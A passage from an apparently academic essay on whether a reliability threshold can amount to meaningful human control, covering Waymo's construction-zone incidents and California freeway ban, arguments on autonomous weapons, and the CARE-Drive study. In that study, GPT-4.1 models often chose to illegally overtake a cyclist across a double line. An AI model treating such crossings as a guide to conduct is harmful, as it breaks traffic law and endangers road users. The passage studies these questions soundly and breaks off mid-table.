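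Unlike a fixed rate, a human benchmark also changes over time. The British government aims to cut the number of people killed or seriously injured on the roads by 65 per cent by 2035, compared with 2022 to 2024. If it succeeds, a car that only matches the average driver of 2024 will be much more dangerous than the average driver of 2035, but it will still meet any fixed rate it met before. Supporters of a human benchmark can see this as an advantage, because the standard for machines rises as people improve, though manufacturers may prefer a fixed target.

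### The standard in British law

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the Secretary of State for Transport to prepare a statement of safety principles, and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The statement must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make British roads safer with these vehicles than without them. "Careful and competent" is already the legal benchmark for whether a person is driving safely, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains.

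Before the Act, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform, consulted on three possible standards. An automated vehicle would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. All the respondents agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but were divided on everything beyond that. The commissions therefore recommended in their 2022 report that the minister set the standard.

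The government of the day proposed the standard of a competent and careful driver, which 56 per cent of respondents supported and 39 per cent opposed. Several wanted a more ambitious standard, while others feared that automated vehicles could not meet this one, so respondents almost certainly had different ideas of how well a competent and careful driver drives.

The draft statement of June 2026 sets the standard at the lowest level the Act allows, equivalent to careful and competent drivers. According to *Automated vehicles*, nobody has defined a higher standard. It also says that introducing one would delay the safety benefits and risk adding to the requirements of a planned United Nations regulation that uses the same benchmark. The consultation was open until 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expected the final statement to go to Parliament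 in 2027.

The draft describes how a careful and competent driver behaves but does not give a crash rate. Its ten principles include obeying traffic law, including temporary restrictions such as those at roadworks, and responding safely to instructions from the emergency services. Another is to avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to one group of road users, so a car could not make up for hitting more cyclists by protecting more motorists.

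Some people had suggested a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The government decided against one because early fleets would be too small to yield statistically significant results, police collision data are unreliable in some regions, and crash figures arrive too late to inform the decision to authorise a vehicle. Human drivers don't have to show a low crash rate to get a licence either. A learner in Great Britain fails the driving test for a single serious fault, however well the rest of the drive went. Two government agencies have adapted the driving examiners' framework for automated vehicles. The Dutch vehicle authority defines the careful and competent driver more specifically, as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

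The British government expects that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such drivers and road safety will improve. This inference is reasonable but has not yet been confirmed on British roads, where no self-driving vehicles operate at scale. Inferring from a good safety record that vehicles behave well in each kind of situation is much weaker, as Waymo's experience in 2026 shows.

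### Waymo's record and the freeway ban

Waymo found that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse, over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, also reports a decision that seems to contradict these figures. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways.

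The DMV announced the ban on 17 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman said that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones with workers, vehicles and equipment.

Two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that video showed an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in its other markets too.

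The safety record and the ban are compatible because a crash rate includes only crashes. The three cars near Burlingame did not hit anything, so they did not affect Waymo's crash rate. Waymo had already reported 13 entries into freeway construction zones in April and May, so these three brought the total to 16. If all 16 had happened during the 50 million miles of the IIHS study and each had ended in an additional crash, Waymo would have had 80 crashes instead of 64, still 61 per cent fewer than the 203 expected of human drivers. If closed lanes are rare enough, a car could ignore every one of them and still crash far less often than the average driver, just as the army's sensor could miss every child in a wheelchair and still meet its requirement.

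The overall crash rate also doesn't show differences between cities. In the IIHS study, the crash rate of Waymo vehicles was lower than that of human drivers by 76 per cent in Phoenix and 71 per cent in Los Angeles, but by only 35 per cent in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

Waymo explained the spring incidents in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April did not recognise signs that a ramp was closed and drove past them into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking a closed lane on 18 May. Waymo attributed this to the software failing to recognise the construction zone,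 giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

These causes correspond roughly to Fischer and Ravizza's distinction between receptivity and reactivity. A car that doesn't recognise a closed lane lacks receptivity, while one that recognises it but drives in to avoid something less important has a problem with reactivity. Another recall involved a clearer problem with reactivity. On faster roads, Waymo's cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane they might be unable to cross, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Similarly, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. A crash rate doesn't show which capacity failed, and engineers need to know this because better recognition won't help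 a car that already recognises the hazard.

Waymo's software update in June was meant to improve how its cars recognized and prioritized construction zones. Every self-driving car had it by 29 June, yet three cars entered the Burlingame closure in November. Later that month, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because vehicles had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

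Waymo easily passes if the benchmark is the average driver's crash rate. But the British draft's standard is a careful and competent driver, and the draft mentions both roadworks and the emergency services, so by that standard these incidents count against the cars even though nobody was hurt. The case is therefore a strong objection to using one overall crash rate as the reliability threshold, but a much weaker objection to comparing machines with people one consideration at a time.

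Potter reports that before the DMV reopens the freeways to Waymo, it also wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to particular hazards, including construction zones and emergency vehicles. The news coverage gives no figure for "reliably". A human benchmark could supply one if we knew how often careful drivers detect these hazards and respond correctly.

### Whether people miss the same signs

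Waymo called the November events "largely isolated incidents" and pointed out that those on Route 101 involved no injuries or collisions. People also drive into roadworks by mistake, so a defender of the company could say that the DMV was holding Waymo's cars to a higher standard than human drivers.

To settle this, we would need to compare how often careful human drivers and Waymo's cars enter closed lanes, as a share of the closures they come across. The company's recall report gives neither rate. It lists 13 entries into construction zones, but not how many zones the cars avoided. Statistics on crashes in roadworks would not provide the rates either, because a car can enter a closure without crashing. Driverless cars also log their journeys, whereas a person who briefly enters a closed lane may never tell anyone. Researchers could use cameras at a sample of closures to count both in the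 same way. Without such a comparison, the fact that people also make this mistake does not show that Waymo's cars make it less often.

Even if automated cars and human drivers fail at the same rate, they might not be equally dangerous. Cars that run the same software are likely to fail together, while human drivers vary more. Five cars made the same mistake on one day in Phoenix, seven did so on one day in the Bay Area, and three near Burlingame. A road crew that can cope with one stray driver may not be able to cope with seven. On the other hand, a software update that works improves every car at once, while a driving course improves only the drivers who take it.

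Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that human drivers are a reasonable starting point for measuring safety, but that robotaxis will have to be "magnitudes safer" to expand. He also thinks people expect robots to be better than humans. He may well be right about what the public will accept, but that doesn't show that a car needs to be safer than a careful driver to be under human control.

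### Safety without control

If researchers collected these figures and found that Waymo's cars matched careful drivers at closures, at school buses and everywhere else, we would know that the cars were safe, but not that anyone controlled them. A passenger asleep in a taxi with an excellent driver is also safe, but does not control the car. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want human control to prevent unreasonable risks, but also to ensure that human responsibility does not "evaporate" and that people have somewhere to turn when things go wrong. An error rate is relevant only to the risks. If a human driver and a machine each hit one pedestrian in the same number of miles, the driver can be held responsible for the first accident, but the second may leave a responsibility gap.

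The best reply is that the human benchmark sets a level for tracking and does not replace tracing, which a law can deal with separately. The British Act does this by making a regulated body responsible for each authorised vehicle. We accept that a car with a careful driver tracks the relevant considerations, even though the driver will sometimes miss a sign. If an automated car responds to each of those considerations at least as often, it is hard to deny that it tracks them too, unless we also deny it of the car with the driver. Any remaining difference between the two must lie in something other than reliability.

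This reply works only if the comparison covers each consideration separately and includes those that matter to the people behind the system. After May, both Waymo and the DMV wanted the cars to stay out of closed lanes, but in November three of them drove into one. Even if people often make the same mistake, those cars did not do what the people responsible for them wanted. Waymo could still take its cars off freeways in every market when it decided to stop driverless freeway rides, so it had more control over where they drove than over how they responded to cones.

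## The view that no level of reliability amounts to control

On the third view, no level of reliability amounts to control, because control depends on who decides, whereas reliability only describes what a system does. Control is always a power like Waymo's to take its cars off the freeways, which the company could do whether they drove well or badly. A weapon that never struck a wrong target would be extremely safe, but if no person decided on its attacks, no person would control them.

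Defenders of this view apply it mainly to killing, and hardly anyone extends it to all machines. Nobody asks for a human decision each time a lift stops at a floor, for example. Similar arguments could, however, cover arrest, deportation or the denial of health care.

### A human decision in each attack

Asaro (2012) states the view fully in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*. Asaro, a philosopher of technology who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, proposes a treaty that would forbid taking a life in any use of force without "an informed and considered human decision" about that life. He argues that tests could show whether a machine makes life-and-death decisions well enough, but not whether it should make them at all. He thinks "no measure of performance" would make a machine an acceptable replacement for a human when a state decides about someone's rights.

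Asaro's main reason is that the law of war requires deliberation as well as correct results. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under Red Cross guidance, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause enough harm, would cause that harm directly, and is designed to support one side against the other. A man who shoots at soldiers to defend himself from an unlawful attack does not meet the last condition, so an attacker has to interpret what the man is doing and why. An attacker must also weigh civilian lives against the military objective, and neither has a fixed value. Asaro doubts that machines will make these judgments well soon, but he would still object if they did. He compares the decision to attack to a trial, where defendants have a right to question how the rules apply to them and to appeal to human understanding. On this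 reasoning, a program that predicted every verdict correctly would still deprive defendants of a trial.

Asaro also argues from the way armies delegate authority. A general can pass it to a colonel, and the colonel to a captain, but at each level a responsible person takes it on and the superior has a duty to oversee that person. A weapon cannot be responsible for anything, so nobody can delegate this authority to it.

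Arkin hopes that machines will obey the law better than frightened soldiers do. Even if a machine could tell civilians from combatants better than any soldier, Asaro would have it advise the soldier rather than decide when to fire. Remote operation already removes much of the fear by taking soldiers out of danger, without automating the decision to fire.

Suppose that a machine classifies 99 people in 100 correctly as civilians or combatants, a soldier gets 90 in 100 right, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the machine is right 11 times out of 12, so a soldier who always overrules it will usually be wrong. But if the weapon fires only when both identify a combatant, it will fire at one civilian in 1,000, compared with one in 100 if the machine decides alone. It will also fail to fire at about 11 combatants in 100 instead of one. In practice the errors won't be independent,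 because people tend to trust a machine that is usually right. Still, this is a good argument for giving the soldier a veto. The argument depends on reliability and would fail if the soldier's judgement added nothing to the machine's, but Asaro would want the soldier involved even then.

Asaro does not accept just any human decision. The person making it must have enough time, training and information, and must be accountable, so the button-presser in Article 36's example would not qualify. These requirements also come in degrees, so Asaro's principle replaces the threshold for reliability with one for the quality of the human decision. If ten minutes is enough time to deliberate and two seconds isn't, someone has to draw a line in between.

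Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe both Asaro and the lawyer Mary Ellen O'Connell as requiring an operator to take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. In *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, O'Connell rejects the idea that states may reinterpret the relevant legal and moral principles to keep up with weapons technology. One reason to want the decision close to the attack is that the scene can change, for example if children walk into a street that was empty when the commander last looked. That reason concerns accuracy, so it would no longer apply if the weapon could reliably detect the children and hold its fire. Anyone who still insisted on a near-time decision would have to hold that a person should make the judgement for its own sake.

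### Dignity

Many opponents of autonomous weapons explain this by appealing to human dignity. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called the use of unmanned systems to deliver force in law enforcement an "affront to human dignity", according to the ICRC blog post *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). Human Rights Watch argues that a machine cannot understand or respect the value of a life because it is not alive, and that its algorithms reduce people to data points. Both points would apply equally to a weapon that killed only lawful targets. Kahn (2022) calls the resulting position "Prohibitionism" and grants that its premises are intuitive and its policy implications clear, but looks for an alternative.

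*Crimes of Dispassion* extends the argument to the people who use such weapons. It holds that killing by machine dehumanises them as well as their targets, because authorisation and routine wear down moral restraint. Unlike the claim about targets, this claim depends on facts about soldiers, so research could in principle confirm or refute it.

Some people who worry about autonomous weapons do not rely on dignity, and Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, notes that philosophers have criticised the appeal to it. One difficulty is that an artillery shell does not understand the value of life either, and a gunner who fires at map coordinates may never learn who was there. If dignity requires someone to consider each victim as a person, much ordinary warfare violates it. A defender of the dignity argument can accept this and condemn such shelling too,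 or reply that the gunner could at least have thought about the victims. However, the person who launched the autonomous weapon could also have thought about them.

Even if the dignity argument succeeds, it shows only that killing by machine is wrong, not that nobody controls it. A torturer violates the victim's dignity while in full control. Someone could therefore accept a reliability threshold for control and still want to ban the weapons that meet it.

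Wood (2026) complains that some demands for meaningful human control are "bans in disguise". They look like conditions for using autonomous weapons, but no weapon could meet them while operating autonomously. The charge applies to anyone who asks engineers for a controllable autonomous weapon while defining control in a way that makes one impossible, but not to Asaro, who openly calls for a ban.

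### Control through planning

The military lawyer's answer to Asaro is that people can make the important decisions before the weapon is in the air. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's targeting process*, points out that no rule in the law of war requires a weapon to tell civilians from combatants by itself. The law requires attacks to have lawful effects, which an army can achieve through the weapon's abilities or the way it uses the weapon.

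Under NATO's procedure, people decide a great deal before an attack. The alliance's political council sets goals and approves broad sets of targets, such as ground forces or supply depots. The commander's staff then work out which effects they need, choose and check targets, compare the available weapons and assign one. The unit that receives the task plans it in more detail, including the time and direction of the attack. Afterwards, the staff assess the results and use them to revise the plan.

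Roorda places the central decision at the last point at which people can influence the direct violent effects. A sniper reaches this point when pulling the trigger. A crew that can reprogram a cruise missile in flight reaches it some time after launch. With a weapon that searches an area for tanks and attacks those it finds, the point comes at launch, perhaps long before anything explodes. Whoever makes the decision needs to know the situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what could change before it strikes, how good the intelligence is, and what the orders and the law require.

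So an imperfect weapon is acceptable if it suits the situation. A weapon that cannot distinguish tanks from lorries poses no problem in a stretch of desert containing only 20 tanks, but in a town with 20 tanks and 180 lorries, nine out of ten of the vehicles it might strike are lorries. A commander can make up for the defect by shrinking the search area, shortening the mission, closing roads or choosing another weapon. Roorda adds that greater sophistication may lead to tighter limits, because a commander finds it harder to predict how a complex weapon will respond. A high success rate would not help much if the commander couldn't predict when the weapon would fail.

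Roorda and Asaro reach different conclusions, but both think that control comes from a person's decision and that a machine's good performance cannot replace it. They disagree about how far ahead of the attack the decision may come and how specific it has to be. For Roorda, a commander may decide to attack whatever tanks are in the area, but Asaro wants someone to consider the particular lives at stake.

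Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) think Roorda's kind of solution, which they call the Dutch or "wider loop" approach, allows too much. Planning helps little with targets of opportunity, which appear only after the plan is complete. It also leaves the weapon without human restraint once it is on its way, which is especially worrying among civilians. Roorda could reply that planners may avoid such missions, an option he lists. The reply works, but it means planning provides control only where planners can predict what the weapon will meet. Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a uniform rule for every weapon and every use as too restrictive, which counts against Asaro.

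Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with each side in part. Like Roorda, they hold that people can control something from a distance in time and space, and that the duties attached to a post help to make its holder responsible. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, on what a general would have to assess before using such a weapon, including whether it can operate within the law in that place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. A general may have an official duty to understand all this and still not understand it. And a commander who has come to rely on computers may no longer feel responsible for what the computers do.

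They agree with Asaro about the robots of 2018, which could not follow the reasoning that the law requires. Such a robot would not be under meaningful human control if it could start an attack without supervision in an unstructured environment. But they reach this conclusion because the robots were not good enough, and they leave open the possibility that better ones, with better institutions and suitable missions, could be under control without anyone approving each attack. They therefore do not accept Asaro's central claim that no such improvement would be enough.

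### The commander who wants an unlawful attack

In their 2018 paper, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. They count the weapon as fully under her control because it tracks her own bad reasons and also meets the tracing condition, since she understands it and is plainly culpable. The example is a problem for any reliability threshold based on the law.

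Suppose she wants to destroy all forty vehicles in a district, ten military and thirty civilian, and the weapon does so. It responds correctly to her wishes in all forty cases, but to the law in only ten. If control required 99 per cent compliance with the law, she might plead that the weapon was not under her control. No court should accept that excuse, because she chose the weapon for what it would do.

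A threshold based on her wishes avoids this result but creates a worse one for regulators. An army could certify a weapon as under human control because the weapon reliably carried out massacres. The 2018 paper allows for this, since it treats control as necessary for good conduct but not sufficient. Roorda also admits that people can use any weapon unlawfully. But Article 36 wanted the phrase to mark what is acceptable in war, and on this reading the phrase cannot do that alone.

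The word "reason" has two meanings here. A motivating reason is what moves someone to act, and a normative reason is what really counts in favour of the action. A driver who turns left to reach the hospital, not knowing that the road is closed, has a motivating reason to turn left but no normative one. The commander's weapon tracks her motivating reasons but not the normative reasons against killing civilians, which apply to her whether or not she cares about them.

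There is a strong argument that tracking must concern normative reasons. The account borrows its idea of control from Fischer and Ravizza, who wanted to explain why someone with an irresistible addiction lacks control. Such addicts respond very well to what motivates them, since they want the drug and take it, but they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. If responding to motivation were enough for control, the theory would count them as being in control and could not draw the distinction it was meant to draw between them and people who can stop.

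Wood's example of a thermostat, by contrast, suggests that a system need not track moral reasons to be under human control. A smart thermostat learns to keep an office at whatever temperature feels like 72°F to its user. One day the user wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room, although a colleague coming to a meeting has a medical condition and could fall ill in the cold. The thermostat fails to respond to a strong moral reason, but Wood thinks that it is still under the user's control, and that the user has simply neglected a duty to the colleague. This seems right about the thermostat. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that the relevant considerations depend on the task, and that this task never included looking after visitors' health. They could not give that answer about a weapon, because its task always includes sparing civilians. Wood's defence of autonomous weapons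 also does not cover the commander, because it assumes that the people who deploy them are trying to obey the law.

### Whose control is it?

A further problem arises if tracking concerns normative reasons, because on some moral theories these reasons are the same for everyone. A classical utilitarian, for example, thinks that each of us has reason to do whatever produces the most happiness. On such a theory, a car that brakes for a pedestrian responds to a reason shared by its passenger, its designer, the minister who approved it and a stranger on another continent. Even if the car brakes correctly 999 times in 1,000, we cannot tell from this which of these people controls it.

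The problem matters only if tracking is supposed to help identify who is responsible, as some supporters of the account have claimed. They have three ways out:

- They can deny that all reasons are the same for everyone. Many philosophers hold, for example, that I have a special reason not to steal, which differs from a reason to reduce the amount of theft in the world. But then the account of control would be incompatible with utilitarianism and similar theories, which have many supporters.
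- They can return to motivating reasons. These are states of particular people's minds, so there is no doubt whose they are. The cost is that the account can no longer borrow its support from theories on which the addict lacks control.
- They can stop using tracking to identify anyone, and leave that job to tracing.

Relying on the tracing condition changes the account least, since the account already includes it. It also lets us keep a threshold based on the law in the case of the unlawful commander. Her weapon falls below that threshold, but she remains responsible because she knowingly released it. Similarly, we hold drunk drivers responsible for crashes they could no longer prevent, because they chose to drink and drive. However, this approach means giving up the 2018 paper's claim that her weapon was under control.

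It also concedes to the third view that a success rate can show that a system responds to what matters, but that we need separate evidence to know who is in charge of it.

### Giving up a task to gain control

People often hand a task to a machine because they want more control over the result. Di Nucci (2020), in *The Control Paradox*, starts from the observation that new technology meant to improve our control over a task often makes us fear that machines are taking control away. According to the Living Library, he compares this to politics, where voters delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better and then feel powerless.

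The paradox suggests a reply to Asaro. Suppose a commander wants to destroy tanks and spare lorries, and a scout identifies vehicles correctly 90% of the time and a sensor 99%. The results will match the commander's intentions more often with the sensor, so it seems odd to say that using it reduces the commander's control. If control required performing each step ourselves, we would lose some every time we used a reliable tool.

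Asaro can accept this for a sensor that informs a decision, and he wants better machines to advise soldiers, but he objects to handing over the decision itself. Wood similarly distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems onto which users offload it, but counts fully autonomous weapons among the permitted systems as long as people set suitable limits beforehand. The line is hard to draw in practice. A commander who orders a weapon to destroy a particular tank has decided what to attack, while one who orders it to destroy "any threat" has left most of that decision to the weapon, even if it identifies threats very reliably.

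Delegation looks much less like giving up control when people can withdraw it, as when voters dismiss their representatives or Waymo recalls its cars. A weapon that nobody can stop after launch lacks this safeguard, however dependable it is. This is a good reason to prefer weapons with a working off switch, though Roorda would count the decision to launch as control even without one.

### What the control is for

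Critics of the concept of meaningful human control object that all sides argue about it without saying which human should control what, or why. A designer can control the data a system learns from, an operator can decide when to use the system, and a government can forbid some uses. A pedestrian in front of a driverless car controls none of this, but still needs to know whether the car has detected them.

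The purpose matters most for the reliability threshold, because a success rate can settle some questions about control but not others:

| Why people want human control | What it requires | Can a success rate settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| To prevent mistakes | Whichever combination of people and machines makes the fewest | Yes |
| To have someone responsible | A clear assignment of duties, at any stage | No |
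| To respect the dignity of those affected | A human who makes the final decision | No |
| To let people consent or object | An explanation they can understand and a way to challenge the decision | No |
| To keep the public's trust | Visible human involvement, even if it adds no safety | Only as far as trust depends on safety |

Some of the disagreement between the three views disappears once people state their purpose. A hospital that wants to miss fewer cries for help can compare error rates, and if adding a nurse leads to more mistakes, it has no safety reason to add one. But if a patient wants a person to make their end-of-life decisions, the hospital cannot meet that request by citing the machine's record.

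For some decisions, there may be no record of how reliable the system is. Checking whether a system meets a reliability threshold requires comparing its answers with the correct ones. If a court keeps someone in prison because a program has labelled them "high risk", nobody can find out whether that person would have committed another crime if released.

The remaining disagreement is about what control is. On the first two views, a system is under control only if its behavior varies with the relevant considerations. On the third view, control is an authority that someone exercises. Suppose two weapons would make the same strikes in any circumstances, but a trained officer with time to think approves every strike by one, while the other chooses its targets alone after launch. Both weapons track the relevant considerations equally well, so on the first two views any difference in control must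 come from tracing. Asaro would say that only the weapon with the officer is under human control. Further tests cannot resolve this disagreement, because both weapons would give the same results in every test.

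## What counts as a correct response, and how it is measured

Tests can establish a rate of correct responses only if the testers know which responses are correct. This is easy to know for the army's sensor, because a child is either near the target or not. It is harder to know for a car stuck behind a slow cyclist on a road with a double line. Even if the car detects the cyclist, the line and the empty lane perfectly, people can still disagree about whether it should overtake.

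### Near and distant reasons

People usually have several reasons for wanting a car to do something. A driver who steers right may want to leave the motorway, get home and be rested for work the next day, and all three reasons explain the turn. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange such reasons on a scale by how closely they influence what the system does. Near reasons are intentions, such as braking now or steering right. Plans, such as getting home safely, are more distant, and laws and social norms are more distant still. A reason's place on the scale doesn't depend on how much time passes before the system acts, so a rover on Mars that avoids a crater 14 minutes after someone on Earth decides to steer away from it is still responding to a near reason.

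A system can respond well to near reasons, such as a driver's commands, and fail to respond to distant ones, such as his wish to arrive alive. In 2016 a Tesla Model S drove into a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car was in Autopilot mode, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to keep watching the road. It would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake and returned control if he had taken the wheel, so it would have passed a test that measured only whether it obeyed commands. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio argue that it failed in two ways to respond to his wish to arrive alive. It did not detect the lorry. It also did not detect that he was unable to step in, so it did not slow down and stop in the emergency lane after he had ignored its warnings.

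A tester can't calculate what share of journeys end safely just from the share of commands a car carries out correctly. Suppose a car carries out 99.9 per cent of its driver's commands correctly and a journey involves 500 commands. If the failures are independent, about 61 per cent of journeys will have none (0.999 to the power of 500). But more than 61 per cent may end safely, because most of the failures may be harmless.

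A car sometimes has to act against a near reason to satisfy a more distant one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that it should respond to the nearest reason that does not conflict with a more distant one. They imagine Lucy, who insists on steering her own car through fog. When a wreck appears in her lane, the car takes over and swerves around it, because she also wants to get home safely. John comes to the same wreck and wants to drive on, but his car pulls over because the law obliges him to offer help.

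If testers counted obeyed commands, both cars would fail. If they counted safe journeys home, Lucy's car would pass, but John's would pass only if they counted compliance with the duty to rescue. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not insist on their rule, and they accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a car should track. A threshold therefore has to specify which reasons testers use to count successes. Otherwise a manufacturer could report the success rate for near reasons, which is likely to be higher because cars already respond more reliably to pedals and steering wheels than to plans.

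### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even when everyone agrees on which reasons count, there may be no single correct response. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and it usually wouldn't. Kozlovski calls such cases "reasons underdetermination" and thinks they are common.

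His argument starts from the tracking condition, which requires a system to identify the relevant reasons, weigh them against each other, and act on the result. But if the reasons favour no option, the weighing has no result to act on. Even if the system identified and weighed every reason perfectly, the condition would not determine what it should do.

Kozlovski gives the example of an officer who must respond to a mutiny by soldiers with real grievances. The officer could negotiate or punish them harshly, and has to balance justice against expedience and deterrence against reconciliation. Kozlovski finds it absurd for a programmer to give each of these considerations a number and calculate the best response, because there is no unit for measuring justice, and more information or computing power would not help.

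Kozlovski considers three proposals for deciding what a system should track. One restricts tracking to normative reasons, and another to the reasons within a moral operational design domain. Both leave fewer reasons, but those that remain can still conflict with none outweighing the others. The third places reasons on a scale from near to distant, which he thinks would need a common unit of measurement that may not exist.

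His objection to the scale seems too strong, because a ranking doesn't need a unit. To apply the rule to Lucy, we only need to know that her plan to get home safely is more distant than her wish to steer, not how much more distant. But the rule settles conflicts only between reasons at different distances. Justice and deterrence are both distant reasons, so the rule would not help the officer.

Kozlovski outlines three possible remedies but leaves their development to future research:

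- Designers could make systems detect underdetermined cases and flag them for a person to decide.
- They could build in a method that philosophers have proposed for human choices, such as adopting one precise reading of a vague standard. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests another, which is to commit oneself to one option and thereby create a new reason for it.
- They could look for ways to achieve human control that do not centre on reasons, though Kozlovski thinks tracking can hardly avoid them.

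Flagging is the easiest to combine with a threshold, but it works better when people have time to think about the flagged case. A doctor deciding which of two patients should receive an organ first can do this, but a driver approaching a cyclist may have only a few seconds. If underdetermined cases are as common as Kozlovski believes, a system that flags all of them may also be of little use.

His argument is compatible with a reliability threshold, but it changes how testers should score the answers. Suppose 800 of 1,000 test cases have one right answer and the other 200 have two acceptable ones. If the answer key lists only one answer for each case, a flawless system that chooses at random between acceptable options will score about 900. It would fail a 99 per cent threshold, while a system that had learned the key-writer's preferences could pass. If the key accepts both options, the flawless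 system will score 1,000.

However, a more generous key can hide bias. For example, the 200 cases might be pairs of job candidates, a man and a woman, neither of whom is better. If the software always chooses the man, each choice is acceptable by itself, but the pattern shows that the software responds to something irrelevant. Testers would have to look for such patterns as well as mark each answer. They would also have to limit how many of the 800 clear cases a system may flag, because a system that flagged everything would never give a wrong answer.

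### Scoring a path by people's reasons

Some engineers do put numbers on conflicting reasons. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, score four possible paths for a car behind a cyclist on a road where overtaking is illegal. They consider a policymaker who wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants enough space and does not want a car close behind for long. Each person has a weight, w, and the three weights add up to 1. F(T) is a number from 0 to 1 for how well path T satisfies that person's reason, averaged over the length of the manoeuvre. The score of a path is:

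S(T) = B × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

The factor B equals 1 when the weights are equal, falls as they become more uneven, and reaches 0 if anyone's weight is 0. It is meant to discourage designers from ignoring anyone.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind the cyclist scored lowest. Giving the cyclist more weight favoured the widest gap, and giving the policymaker more weight favoured staying behind. Small changes in the weights could change which path scored highest. Suryana and colleagues conclude that no path is best under every weighting, and they do not say which weights are right.

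Equal concern for all three people oddly favours the path that leaves the cyclist the least room. Averaging probably explains part of this, because a close pass lasts only a few seconds. Similarly, the illegal crossing lowers the policymaker's satisfaction only slightly if the car soon returns to its lane. Suryana and colleagues acknowledge that a police officer might not see the law as a matter of degree. The factor B doesn't protect the cyclist either, because it depends only on the weights. It multiplies all four scores by the same number, so it cannot change which path comes first.

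In the simulation, the software starts to compare alternative paths when the current path's score drops below 0.7. This cut-off does not set how reliably the software must respond. A regulator could set a reliability threshold by requiring the car to take the highest-scoring path on 999 occasions in 1,000, but meeting this requirement would show only that the car follows the chosen weights.

### A test that changes the situation

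*CARE-Drive*, published in February 2026, uses the same dilemma but changes features of the scene and records whether the decision changes, which is closer to what tracking means. It tests three OpenAI vision-language models, GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions mini and nano. Each model received a simulated picture of the road and a written description, and had to choose between overtaking the cyclist and staying behind.

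In some runs the instructions also contained 13 kinds of human reason, including safety, compliance with rules, efficiency, comfort and fairness. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the others against each other. The researchers also varied whether they asked the model to reason step by step or to explore both options as separate branches. They ran each configuration 30 times on a road with no other traffic, after the car had followed the cyclist for 24 seconds. The table shows how many times out of 30 each model chose to overtake:

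| Instructions | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human reasons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Human reasons | 20 | 15 | 0 |
| Human reasons, step by step | 30 | 28 | 8 |
| Human reasons, separate branches | 30 | 25 | 11 |

No model crossed the line without being given the reasons, even when the researchers asked for step-by-step or branching reasoning. The largest model nearly always crossed it when given both the reasons and a method of reasoning.

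The researchers then tested GPT-4.1 with separate branches and added an oncoming car. They varied the time to collision with that car, whether another car was behind, whether the passenger was in a hurry, how long the car had been following the cyclist, and whether GPT-4.1 had to keep its explanation to a few sentences. They ran each of the 120 combinations 30 times, which gave 3,600 decisions, and fitted a statistical model to estimate the effect of each change. The statistical model predicts overtaking in 12.4 per cent of runs at its baseline, which is a time to collision of 1.7 seconds, no car behind, no hurry, 12 seconds of waiting and no limit on the explanation.

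| Change from the starting point | Odds of overtaking multiplied by | Predicted rate of overtaking |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision of 8.5 seconds | 20.4 | 74.3% |
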